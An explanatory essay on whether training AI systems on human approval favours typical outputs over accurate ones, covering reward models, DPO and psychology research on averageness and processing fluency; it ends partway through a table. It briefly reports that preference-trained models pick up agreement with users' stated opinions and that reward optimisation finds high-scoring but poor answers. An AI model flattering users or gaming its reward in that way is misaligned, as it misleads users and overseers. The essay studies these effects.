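# Does training AI on human approval favour the typical over the accurate?

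## The argument and its terms

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots, image generators and recommendation systems, partly on human approval. Approval can be a choice between two outputs, a rating or a click. It lets developers teach a system qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as what makes one poem better than another, but it also teaches the system whatever else influenced people's judgements. Psychologists have found that people often like things that are typical of their kind and easy to take in. If the people who judge AI outputs share this tendency, training on their judgements may push systems towards average or stereotyped outputs and make them less accurate.

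The effect of favouring typical answers would depend on the request. "Tell me a joke about coffee" has countless decent answers, yet *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with five identical replies, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. A system that favours the typical gives each person a passable joke, but it gives everyone the same one. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this loss of variety, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time although many good answers exist.

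The question "What is the capital of France?" has only one right answer, which is also the answer that most texts on the subject give. Favouring the typical does no harm here and may even help, but it would do harm on a question that most texts get wrong.

### How approval trains a model

A chatbot starts as a *base model*, which its developers train only to predict text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It continues the text, but does not necessarily answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that a base model given the question about France may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. The same textbook gives the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model's continuation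 named George W. Bush, then mentioned Arizona's senator, a law on internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both replies include the right name but differ in the rest of the text.

The first of the later stages is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the texts are now questions with good replies. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, was trained on about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 on about a million, most of them written by other models.

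Imitation gives a model an answer to copy but doesn't show it which other answers would have been worse. To supply that information, developers collect *pairwise comparisons*, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces let the rater record how strong the preference is, though developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. The winner is only the better of the two answers shown, and both may be true or both false. The judge can be a person or a model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the source of the comparisons as "a human labeler or a scoring model", and according to Lambert nobody outside the companies knows how they mix human and machine judgements for their latest models.

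A choice between two answers is a yes or a no, while training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose one joke has a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the higher-scoring joke should win with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since the probability depends only on the difference.

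Training applies the formula in reverse, inferring scores from choices. If two jokes are equally funny but 55 raters in 100 pick the more familiar one, the score gap that best fits those choices is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20, in favour of the familiar joke. The formula does not separate the part of a score that comes from humour from the part that comes from familiarity.

A *reward model* extends such scores to answers that nobody has compared. Developers take a language model, add a small component that converts its representation of an answer into a single number, and adjust the whole model until chosen answers tend to outscore rejected ones. For each pair, they try to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point, 0.69 if the two answers tie, and 1.31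 if the chosen answer trails by one point. Using any feature that helps predict the choice lowers the loss, whether or not the instructions to raters mentioned that feature. According to Lambert, the features that have passed from comparisons into finished models include long answers, certain formatting habits and agreement with the user's stated opinions.

The language model then writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of the ones that scored well. Pushed too far, this procedure finds answers that score highly without being good, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises is

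$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes each answer that the trained model writes, finds the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become, and averages the results.

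Suppose, for example, that the starting model told a certain joke one time in ten, and the trained model tells it every time. The divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward, so the change is an improvement under the training objective only if the joke scores more than 0.23 above the average for the starting model's answers. Halving $\beta$ halves the penalty. A large $\beta$ preserves the spread of the starting model's answers, along with any leanings it had.

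*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with each measured against the starting model. DPO has the same objective, and $\beta$ plays the same role, so a leaning in the raters' choices can also reach the model through DPO.

Developers can also train a model with automatic checks of its answers, which don't depend on anyone's preferences. If the sum of the prime numbers below 20 is the question, code can compare the model's final answer with 77 and award one point or none. For a programming task, the code can run the model's program on test cases. The Tülu 3 team named this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* in 2024, and it has since taken up a growing share of the computing power that developers use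 after the base model is finished. Comparisons between answers can also be based on correctness instead of preference. In mathematics, developers sometimes pair a correct solution, labelled as chosen, with an incorrect one, labelled as rejected.

Most current recipes combine the signals. Tülu 3 was trained first by imitation, then on about a million preference pairs, and then on roughly 10,000 checkable prompts. The final training round for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models for separate skills and merging them at the end. A worry about approval therefore concerns the part of a modern system's training that governs jokes, essays, advice and tone, for which no one has a reliable checker.

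### Four meanings of "prototypical"

The claim that people favour the prototypical can mean at least four things, and they do not always go together.

In ordinary speech, "typical" can mean *average*, the centre of a category on some scale, or *most common*. If five households have 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 members, the average size is 3 and the most common is 1, and no household has three members. Heights can be averaged, and a computer can average photographs of faces, but many traits, such as hair colours and punchlines, have no average. For text, researchers usually use log-probability instead, the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives to a passage. Per token, it measures how predictable the wording is, which is closer to how common it is than to an average. Evidence that people like averaged faces is therefore about something different from evidence that they like predictable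 sentences, even if both preferences turn out to have the same psychological cause.

A third meaning is the *ideal example*. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 matters such as hours of television a day. Some participants estimated the average amount, others the ideal and others the normal. They put the average for television at four hours but the normal amount at about three. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, and adding the ideal to a statistical model based on the average improved its predictions of what people judged normal. Bear and Knobe also studied how people judge whether something is a good example of its category. A 35-year-old barista whose daughter has children is a grandmother by definition, but people consider her a worse example of one than an older, retired woman. On Bear and Knobe's account, that judgement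 depends both on what grandmothers are like on average and on what people believe a grandmother should be like.

Lawrence Barsalou's 1985 psychology paper *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* studied both ordinary categories and categories that people form for a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet. Closeness to an ideal predicted which examples people found typical in both kinds of category, while closeness to the average member predicted this only in the ordinary ones. The ideal diet food has no calories, a standard that hardly any food meets, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* notes. This complicates the argument about AI, because a rater who picks the more "prototypical" of two answers may be picking the one nearer to what an answer ought to be, and training on that choice would do no harm.

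The fourth meaning is the *stereotype*: a picture of a group built from the traits that set it apart from others, even where few members have them. The standard illustration is the red-haired Irish. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, put the share of Irish people with red hair at only 10%. Red hair comes to mind because it is more common among the Irish than elsewhere. The paper measures this distinctiveness, which it calls representativeness, by a ratio:

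$$R(t, G) = \frac{\Pr(t \mid G)}{\Pr(t \mid \text{comparison group})}$$

Here $t$ is a trait and $G$ is the group. If, say, 1% of people outside the group have red hair, the ratio for red hair is 0.10/0.01, or 10, and the ratio for all other hair colours together is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Red hair is therefore much more distinctive of the group, even though nine times as many of its members have some other hair colour.

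The economists' model also describes how far such a picture can distort belief. One version calculates a person's beliefs by multiplying each true share by its ratio raised to a power $\theta$, then rescaling the shares to add up to one. When $\theta$ is zero, the person holds the correct belief, 10%. On the same invented figures, the person thinks that about 27% of the Irish have red hair when $\theta$ is one half, and 55% when it is one. These last two beliefs are badly wrong, even though they come from a true difference between groups.

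A stereotype can be right about the majority. Most Swedes are blond, so "blond" is both the distinctive trait and the common one. Bordalo and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same ranking of types from most to least frequent, then in at least one of the groups the most common type is not the most distinctive. If the rankings are opposite, the most common type is the most distinctive in both. Florida is an example of the first case. Its residents differ most from other Americans in the share who are over 65, which is why people think of them as elderly, but only about 17% are that old. The largest age bracket is 19 to 44, much as in the rest of the country. Stereotypes also depend on the comparison group. When the researchers showed people the same group of everyday objects beside a different comparison group, estimates of what the first group contained moved towards whatever now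 made it stand out.

An image generator that always drew the most common kind of Irish person would never draw red hair, while one that drew the stereotype would give almost everyone red hair. Both would lose variety, but the first would understate how common red hair is among the Irish and the second would overstate it. A test that found one tendency would not be evidence of the other.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

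In its plainest sense, "accurate" means true, as in the claim that Paris is the capital of France. An output can also be accurate in the sense that it does what the user asked. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A charming poem that ignores the letter contains no false statement, but it isn't what the user asked for. A pull towards the usual goldfish poem would make outputs less accurate in this second sense, because the usual one has no such constraint.

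In the remaining sense, a set of outputs is accurate if it matches the real spread of cases. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name a US state, the models kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas. Each answer was true and followed the request, but together the answers gave a poor picture of a country with fifty states.

How poor the answers are depends on the spread chosen for comparison. The fifty states could be given equal shares, or shares by population. Zhang and colleagues used how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text of the kind used to train base models. That suits their purpose of finding out whether a trained model has drifted from the text it learned from, but it does not suit every purpose, because web text is itself skewed. A model could match the web perfectly and still misrepresent the country, and a picture of nurses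 or of the Irish that matched the web might repeat the web's stereotypes. For the coffee joke, it is hard to say what the real spread would be, and the complaint is that a user who asks for another joke gets the same one.

### The four premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People like the typical.
2. Their judgements of AI outputs carry that liking.
3. Training passes the liking on, or enlarges it.
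4. Accuracy suffers.

Zhang and colleagues draw on several lines of psychology to support their claim about what people like. People grow fond of what they have met often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. They judge things that come readily to mind to be more likely. They tend to take statements that are easy to process as truer and better, and to examine less closely whatever fits their expectations. Liking and believing can occur separately, since someone can enjoy a familiar tune without believing anything because of it, or believe an easily read falsehood without enjoying it. A fondness for the familiar would therefore lead to dull outputs, while mistaking ease for truth would lead to false ones.

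Even people who strongly prefer typical things in the laboratory might not do so when they rate AI answers. Companies that buy comparisons give raters long instructions, full of priorities and special cases, and a conscientious rater may set personal taste aside. A strict test must also separate typicality from quality. Answers are often common because they are good, so a rater who picks common ones may be responding to quality alone. The term *typicality bias* therefore covers only a preference for the more typical of two outputs that are equally good in other respects. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as true usefulness plus a weight times the log-probability of the answer under a base model. A positive weight means the bias exists, and they report one in a public set of ratings.

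The claim that training passes on raters' liking for the familiar is much weaker than the claim that training enlarges it. In the example of the two equally funny jokes, 55 raters in 100 picked the familiar one. If the finished model tells that joke 55 times in 100, it mirrors its raters, and few people would notice. If it tells the joke 95 times in 100, training has turned a slight preference into near uniformity. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula in which any positive bias toward the familiar narrows the model's choices. But other parts of training, such as imitating example answers, can also narrow them, so a repetitive model does not by itself prove that the raters' bias is responsible.

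The step to accuracy is the easiest to take for granted. Even if all the earlier claims are true, this one could be false, because the typical answer is often the right one. On settled matters of fact, people who know the answer write the same thing, while those who do not are wrong in different ways, so the most common answer is correct. The base model that rambled about 2009 still began with the right president. Most requests are also ordinary, and the user wanted an ordinary answer.

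The claim is strongest when accuracy means that a set of outputs reflects the range of real cases. In that sense, a model that gives one answer every time is inaccurate almost by definition wherever the real cases vary. When accuracy means truth, the link needs evidence, and some of the evidence suggests that variety and truth can change independently. Zhang and colleagues found that prompting a model for several answers with their probabilities restored much of the lost variety without lowering factual accuracy. That result concerns a model already trained, so it leaves open whether training on approval had made the model less truthful. Testing for that requires cases where the familiar answer and the true answer differ: popular misconceptions, questions that resemble a well-known one but have a different solution, and pairs in which the false answer reads better than the true one and the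 rater does not know the subject.

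## Why people like typical things, and when they do not

The first evidence that people like typical things came from faces. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, blended portraits photographically, and people found the blends better looking than the average sitter. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, Langlois and Roggman (1990) digitised three samples of men's faces and three of women's, averaged them by computer, and asked adults to rate the composites and the individual photographs. The raters found the composites more attractive than almost all the faces used to make them, and the advantage grew with the number of faces in the blend.

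A composite of this kind is typical in the sense of average, and it need not look like anyone. Current software warps every face into the average shape of the sample before blending, which keeps the image sharp. Humboldt Face Lab's *The ‘Averageness Hypothesis’ of attractiveness* claims only that people tend to rate a composite above the average rating of its component faces, so some single faces may still be rated higher than the composite. Blending also makes skin smoother and features more even, which might account for the appeal. Langlois, Roggman and Musselman (1994), in *What Is Average and What Is Not Average About Attractive Faces?*, reviewed the proposed alternative explanations and argued that none was adequate.

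Halberstadt and Rhodes (2000), in *The Attractiveness of Nonface Averages*, found a strong relationship between averageness and attractiveness in dogs, birds and wristwatches. People might like average faces because they signal a healthy mate, which would have no bearing on jokes or essays, but that would not explain the result for wristwatches. The researchers therefore proposed that people have a general liking for prototypical things, including average faces. But people might also judge a thing to be more average because they like it. In *It's not just average faces that are attractive* (2003), the same researchers used image-editing software to alter the averageness of birds, fish and cars. Attractiveness went with both the averageness they had created and the averageness that people perceived. These results do not rule out a further, evolved preference for average living things.

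Patterns of random dots are useful for testing whether people like typical things because the patterns have little else to make them attractive. In a method that Posner and Keele introduced in 1968, experimenters scatter dots to make a prototype, then shift them by varying amounts to make distorted versions. The further a version is from the prototype, the harder people find it to classify. In *Prototypes are attractive because they are easy on the mind* (2006), Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues asked participants to classify these patterns and rate their attractiveness, and did the same with common geometric patterns. People liked a dot pattern less the further it was from its prototype, and the difficulty of classifying it explained only part of this effect. In another experiment, the researchers recorded facial muscle activity and found quick signs of pleasure when people looked at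 prototypes. Winkielman summed up the idea in Live Science's *Beauty Boils Down to a Simple Average*: "What you like is a function of what your mind has been trained on."

Faces seem to be like the dots in this respect. *Study illustrates link between average faces, attractiveness* (The Daily Texan, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants distinguished human faces from chimpanzee faces while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. They recognised averaged and highly attractive faces as human faster than unattractive ones, and with a smaller neural response.

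### Ease credited to the object

Winkielman and three colleagues proposed an explanation in 2003, and Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman extended it to art and beauty in 2004. It is based on processing fluency, the ease with which a person perceives or understands something. On this theory, ease feels mildly good because it usually means that the person is making progress and that the object is familiar, and so probably harmless. The person then mistakes this pleasant feeling for a reaction to the object itself. People would therefore like a robin slightly more because they quickly recognise it as a bird.

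The theory also covers things that have little to do with typicality. People generally prefer symmetrical logos, designs and faces, and *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) cites evidence that the mind processes symmetrical patterns more easily. People like names that are easy to pronounce, and buy more of the brands and shares that have them. They also like a picture more when it is shown for longer or with sharper contrast.

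Repetition is the oldest example. Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that more common words tend to have more pleasant associations. *Old Proverbs in New Skins* (Bohrn, Altmann and colleagues, 2012) treats this result as the start of research on the mere-exposure effect. The correlation alone doesn't show that repetition causes liking, because people may talk more about pleasant things. But experimenters have since made people like paintings, calligraphy, faces, brand names and sounds more by repeating them, although the size of the effect depends on how often the item is repeated and how familiar it was at first. Repetition also speeds up processing, as the theory requires.

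Crediting the feeling to the wrong thing is the step that matters most for ratings, and Knight, Flavell and Mattys (2025) tested it directly in *Sounds easy, looks nice*. Participants watched an outline shape drift across a screen while they listened for a brief change of pitch in a tone played with noise. The tone was as loud as the noise on half the trials (easy) and 20 decibels quieter on the other half (hard). After each trial, participants rated how much they liked the shape on a scale from −100 to +100. Each shape appeared with the easy tone for one group and the hard tone for the other.

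In a sample of 40 people, participants rated shapes about 8.5 points higher on a 200-point scale when the accompanying listening task was easy. The difference was 6.6 points in a repeat with 50 people. It was still 5 points when the sound and shape started 1.2 seconds apart, a delay meant to stop the shape from seeming to make the noise. These differences are small, and the effect was less reliable with shapes that stood still. Participants answered nearly all the trials correctly at both levels of difficulty, so it is unlikely that they gave higher ratings just because they were pleased to have succeeded. Similarly, a rater might score an AI's answer higher partly because the page layout or a simple question made the task easier.

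### Proverbs and bank websites

Bohrn's team tested sentences rather than dots and drifting shapes, asking 26 German speakers to judge the beauty of 200 short statements. Some were familiar proverbs, such as "Time is money". Others were familiar proverbs with one word changed, either to a synonym that kept the meaning ("Time means money") or to a word that altered it ("Time eats money"). The set also included unfamiliar proverbs and plain sentences.

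The experiment tested three ideas. If ease gives pleasure, people should prefer the familiar proverbs. A tradition in literary theory holds that art works by making familiar things strange, which slows the reader down. On that view, people should prefer the unfamiliar proverbs. The *optimal innovation* hypothesis of Rachel Giora and colleagues is a compromise, predicting that people most enjoy a recognisable phrase with a new twist, such as "weapons of mass distraction". People rated the familiar proverbs the most beautiful. But brain scans gave Giora's hypothesis some support, because regions associated with emotion responded to proverbs with a changed meaning, while proverbs that only had a synonym swapped in engaged attention and error monitoring.

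Familiar proverbs may be familiar because they are good. To control for this, Bohrn and colleagues matched the groups of proverbs for length, word frequency, and the number and type of devices such as rhyme and alliteration. The variant "Time means money" also has the same meaning as "Time is money." Matching cannot capture everything that makes a phrase survive for centuries, so people may still prefer the familiar proverbs partly for their quality.

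Figl, Miniukovich and colleagues (2025) studied a more everyday case, the web page, in *The danger of not being typical*. They collected the home pages of 1,032 banks and had 1,298 online workers rate them, with each worker judging a single quality such as typicality, beauty or complexity. From these they chose eight very typical pages and eight atypical ones, keeping typicality as separate as they could from the other qualities. Then 107 people in Britain and the United States imagined that they were looking for a job as an assistant manager, and judged all 16 banks. Above each page was a short text with either strong or weak arguments for the bank. The researchers discarded ratings of banks that a participant already knew well.

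A typical-looking page raised ratings of the bank's competence by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale, and strong arguments raised them by 0.42. For the bank's appeal as an employer, the increases were 0.53 points for a typical-looking page and 0.64 for strong arguments. With only 16 pages, the estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the 0.69 runs from 0.28 to 1.10), but the effect of a page's look was similar in size to the effect of the arguments' quality.

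Half of the participants also had to keep a pattern of five dots in mind. The researchers expected these distracted people to rely more on the look of the page and less on the arguments, but found no reliable sign of either. People who could give the task their full attention gave typical pages about as much credit as distracted people did, which suggests that careful raters may not be immune. The participants' judgments may still have been reasonable, because a bank that follows the conventions of its trade may well be more competent, and its home page is then a fair clue. The pages rated as typical were also not necessarily close to the average, since the online workers judged typicality for themselves and may have had an ideal page in mind.

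Results for product design are less consistent. Cho, Yoon and Park (2024), in *Neural processing of prototypicality and simplicity of product design*, showed 112 outline drawings of chairs and computer speakers to people in a brain scanner, and analysed the ratings of 19 of them. They showed no reliable preference for typical designs over atypical ones, or for simple designs over complex ones, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest preference. They took longer over designs that were both atypical and complex (1.53 seconds, against about 1.42 for typical ones), so they found these designs harder without liking them measurably less.

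### Exceptions and the replies to them

In 1994, Perrett, May and Yoshikawa raised a well-known objection to the idea that people respond only to averageness in attractive faces. They took a composite of attractive faces and exaggerated its features. According to Diel and Lewis (2022), in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, such exaggerated composites are more attractive than full composites. *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* (1996) reports an experiment in response, which used a caricature generator to move faces closer to the average or further from it. Faces were more attractive the closer they were to the average, and the caricatures were not attractive.

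Both results can be right. Exaggerating the oddities of one person's face usually makes it less attractive, while exaggerating what attractive faces have in common may make it more so. People would then like the average but also be drawn towards an ideal that differs from it, rather as Bear and Knobe's participants placed the normal amount of television between the average and the ideal. The theory of ease does not explain this pull towards the ideal. Its defenders reply that it was never meant to explain every judgement of beauty, only why people prefer whichever of two things is easier to process when all else is equal.

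Another kind of exception is faces that are neither clearly male nor clearly female. In *Johnny Depp, Reconsidered*, Owen, Halberstadt and colleagues (2016) blended ten pairs of photographs, each of a man and a woman, into series that ran from fully male to fully female in steps of ten per cent. About half of the 81 students had to sort each face as male or female before rating its attractiveness. The others only pressed the space bar when a face appeared, then rated it. Ratings rose steadily towards the female end, but in the sorting group they dipped below that trend for the faces in the middle, which also took longest to sort. Statistically, the extra time accounted for the whole dip. The group that pressed the space bar showed no dip.

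The researchers also tested whether any task that makes people look hard at a face would have the same effect, using 112 students and a set of faces that varied in race as well as gender. Sorting the faces by race took about as long as sorting them by gender, but only sorting by gender produced the dip. In both experiments the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance ($p$ = 0.06 and 0.075), so the evidence for that difference is weaker than the evidence for the dip itself.

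Fluency theorists think this result supports their theory, because how typical a face is, and so how easy it is to process, depends on the category the viewer has in mind. A face halfway between male and female is a poor example of a man or a woman but can be a good example of a face. Yoo and colleagues add that people find androgynous faces easy to process and like them when they only have to detect a face. The experiment does not support this addition, because Owen and colleagues report that in the groups that did not sort by gender, people neither liked the blended faces more nor processed them faster.

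Viewers' prior knowledge can have the same effect as a sorting task. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Two Faces of Attractiveness* describes an experiment in which Dutch and New Zealand volunteers rated blends of celebrities' faces. They preferred the blends to the originals when they did not know the celebrities, as the research on composites would predict, but preferred the originals when the celebrities were famous in their own country. A blend of two familiar faces is hard to identify. If text works the same way, a blend of two poets' styles may please most readers but irritate those who know both poets.

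Experience with a category does not always make people prefer its average, either. Diel and Lewis trained students for five days, about an hour a day, to tell apart individual greebles, which are computer-made objects with a body and four protruding parts. The 20 students who passed the final check found distorted greebles more uncanny than ordinary ones, but 24 untrained students did not. Neither group found averaged greebles more attractive than ordinary ones. One possible reason the trained students learned to dislike deviation but not to like the average is that the training rewarded them for noticing individuals, as fame does with celebrities.

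Typicality can also make people like a thing less. Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman found in 2021 that people can rate a pattern lower when it is easier to recognise, if it belongs to a category they feel negative about. One possible explanation is that ease always adds a little pleasure, but also brings bad associations to mind more readily, and these outweigh it. Another is that ease has no value of its own and only strengthens whatever reaction is already there, as in the *fluency amplification model* of Albrecht and Carbon. *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley* found that this model better fit its data on human-like faces, though the evidence was only correlational. The difference matters for the argument about approval because, if ease only amplifies reactions, raters should favour the most typical examples of things they like, such as clear explanations,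 and give their lowest ratings to the most typical examples of things they dislike, such as sales pitches.

People also like novelty. In a 2003 study of industrial design, Hekkert and colleagues found that typicality and novelty each add to liking when the other is held fixed. Novel products tend to be less typical, so a comparison that doesn't separate the two can understate the effect of each. A designer does best to make a kettle, for example, as novel as possible while keeping it instantly recognisable as a kettle. People who rate AI outputs may also like both qualities. Whether training on their choices makes a model duller would depend on which quality varies more among the answers they see.

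Fluency theorists have two replies. The first is that an atypical design becomes easier to take in with enough exposure, so people come to like it more. This explains how tastes change, but not why anyone likes a new design at first sight. The second is that people sometimes want novelty, which leads to the revised theory described below.

Difficult art raises the most serious objection, because the effort seems to be part of the pleasure. Graf and Landwehr replied in 2015 with a two-stage account of liking, which Husselman, Filho and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation*. The viewer first reacts automatically, with pleasure at ease and displeasure at difficulty. Difficulty also signals that there is more to work out, and a viewer who wants the mental exercise goes on to think about the object. If the thinking succeeds, the viewer finds the object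 interesting and may like it more than something that was easy all along. If it fails, the viewer is left confused.

An earlier experiment with abstract art, which Husselman and colleagues summarise, tested this prediction using simple and complex works at five levels of how easily people could find meaning in them. The more easily viewers could find meaning in a work, the more beautiful they rated it. They preferred complex works to simple ones only at the three highest levels, and had no preference at the two lowest. Husselman's team then ran experiments with pictures of graffiti that had already been graded by how interesting they were, and people liked the more interesting ones more. This is weaker support, because an interesting picture may also be better in many other ways.

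On this model, ease still matters, but what people like in the end depends on how easily they find meaning after some thought, which takes time and willingness. A rater with many comparisons to make may stop at the automatic reaction and choose a smooth poem over a difficult but rewarding one, even though they would tire of the smooth one sooner.

### Expectations and goals

Yoo and colleagues, including one of the original theorists, propose a revised theory that covers many of these exceptions. It draws on the idea that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive, and on research into what people want from their beliefs.

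In the revised theory, ease depends on what people expect. A snow shovel, which Marcel Duchamp exhibited as art, is harder to make sense of in a museum than in a garage, and harder for a casual visitor than for an art critic. People also have expectations about how easy something will be, so a Jackson Pollock painting can look chaotic but be surprisingly comfortable to view. The viewer's goals matter too. Someone who wants a clear interpretation will value ease, while someone who enjoys being puzzled may find an easy work disappointing. Content can outweigh all of this. The figures in Picasso's *Guernica* are hard to make out, but people admire the painting largely for its message about war.

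In an experiment on the role of goals, Hansen and Topolinski found that people preferred atypical patterns to typical ones when put in an exploratory frame of mind, but not in a control condition. Silvia and colleagues found that people also differ in what makes abstract art interesting to them. For a larger group of viewers, interest was associated with novelty and complexity, while for a smaller group it was associated with feeling able to understand the picture. An average over all the viewers would have described neither group well, and a single reward model trained on everyone's choices has much the same problem.

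The revision explains more than the original, but it is harder to test. Because either ease or difficulty can please, depending on the viewer's goals, almost any result can fit the theory after the fact. Researchers can test it only if they establish the goal beforehand. Yoo's team offer some predictions that specify the goal. For instance, they predict that people will like an ambiguous painting when asked just to think about it and dislike it when they have to reach a definite conclusion, but they describe this prediction as untested.

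That prediction matters for how companies collect approval. People may welcome a puzzling story when they read for pleasure, but a rater has to decide which of two stories is better. If the revised theory is right, having to decide should push raters towards the easier story, whatever they enjoy in their own time.

### One at a time or side by side

Ease can be absolute or relative. *Absolute fluency* is how quickly and smoothly the mind processes something. *Relative fluency* is how much more easily the mind processes it than the person expected, or than it processed the things nearby. Memory research favours relative fluency. Whittlesea and Williams found that an item seems falsely familiar when it is easier to process than expected, and that ease alone is not enough. The original theory of liking, by contrast, held that people still enjoy prototypical faces and harmonious chords even when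 they know what to expect. Yoo and colleagues call this plausible but say nobody has tested it.

*Everything's Relative?* (Forster, Gerger and Leder, 2015) reports two experiments that separate these possibilities for simple pictures. Both used 96 line drawings of everyday objects, such as an anchor or a spoon, each shown for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. In one experiment, 32 people saw only clear drawings and another 32 saw only drawings overlaid with visual noise. In the other, 33 people saw both kinds. Everyone rated how easy the drawings were to perceive and, in a separate block, how much they liked them.

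| What people saw | Average liking for clear drawings (1–7) | Average liking for noisy drawings (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Only one kind of drawing | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Both kinds, mixed | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The clear drawings felt easier in both experiments, but people liked them more only when they had noisy drawings to compare them with, and then by about one point on the seven-point scale. Judging by the averages, the contrast lowered liking for the noisy drawings rather more than it raised liking for the clear ones, though the two experiments used different people and the second group was older. Time on screen varied for everyone in both experiments and had a small effect on liking in both, as expected if liking depends on contrast.

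Forster and colleagues showed their drawings one at a time, so people had to compare each with their memory of earlier ones. In preference training, people see two answers together and can compare them directly, so ease ought to have at least as much influence. Having to choose one adds to that influence, because a slight feeling that would move a rating by a fraction of a point can decide between two equally good answers.

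There are also reasons for doubt. When people see two things side by side, they may notice that one is merely easier to read and correct for it, which psychologists call *discounting*. Forster's team looked for this in people who had already rated the drawings for ease, since they should have been more alert to its influence when they rated their liking. These people showed the same preference as everyone else. But the experiment used a flicker of visual noise, and its result may not carry over to paragraphs of text. The researchers suggest that with faces or consumer products, familiarity and personal taste might override so subtle an effect. Seeing two answers together also helps people compare their substance, because a mistake in one may stand out when the other gets the point right. And the drawings differed in clarity, which makes things easier to take in but is unrelated to how typical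 they are. A direct test would have people judge the same answers both singly and in pairs, and see whether the more typical ones gain from the pairing.

If typical answers do gain approval from being easy to process, that appeal may not carry over to people who use a finished chatbot, because they usually see only one answer. Participants in both studies could make comparisons, since Figl and colleagues had each participant judge typical and atypical pages in the same session, and Owen and colleagues had each participant rate every face. If the pleasure of ease depends largely on contrast, raters would be rewarding a quality that users would hardly notice.

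## Ease of processing and judgements of accuracy

Ease of processing threatens accuracy more if it makes false answers seem true as well as pleasant. According to Schwarz (2023), people rely on the same feeling of ease to judge beauty and truth. They are therefore likely to find the same things beautiful and true, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant.

The colour of print is one such irrelevant source. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, gave 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. The effect was small,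 about 0.13 standard deviations. Hansen and colleagues later found it especially strong when an easy statement followed a run of harder ones, so contrast in ease seems to matter for belief as it does for liking.

### Repeated statements

Repetition has a larger effect, and psychologists have studied it far more. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, participants heard 40 statements and rated how likely each was to be true. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and others were false (one dated the founding of the People's Republic of China to 1947). In a second session, participants heard 20 of the statements again, mixed with 20 new ones, and gave the repeated ones higher ratings.

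*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues. Participants learned that every statement from a male source was true and every one from a female source false, or the reverse. Later they were more likely to accept a statement labelled false than a new one. Remembering having met a statement, and taking that as a point in its favour, cannot explain this result. Participants had apparently lost track of the label, while the statement had become easier to process.

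Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined the early studies and measured the effect in two ways. Ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter, and repeated statements scored about half a standard deviation above new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, analysed a much larger set of 182 studies and 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report suspiciously large effects, they estimated the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

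The average hides large differences between experiments, some of which bear on how raters work.

| Condition | Average effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
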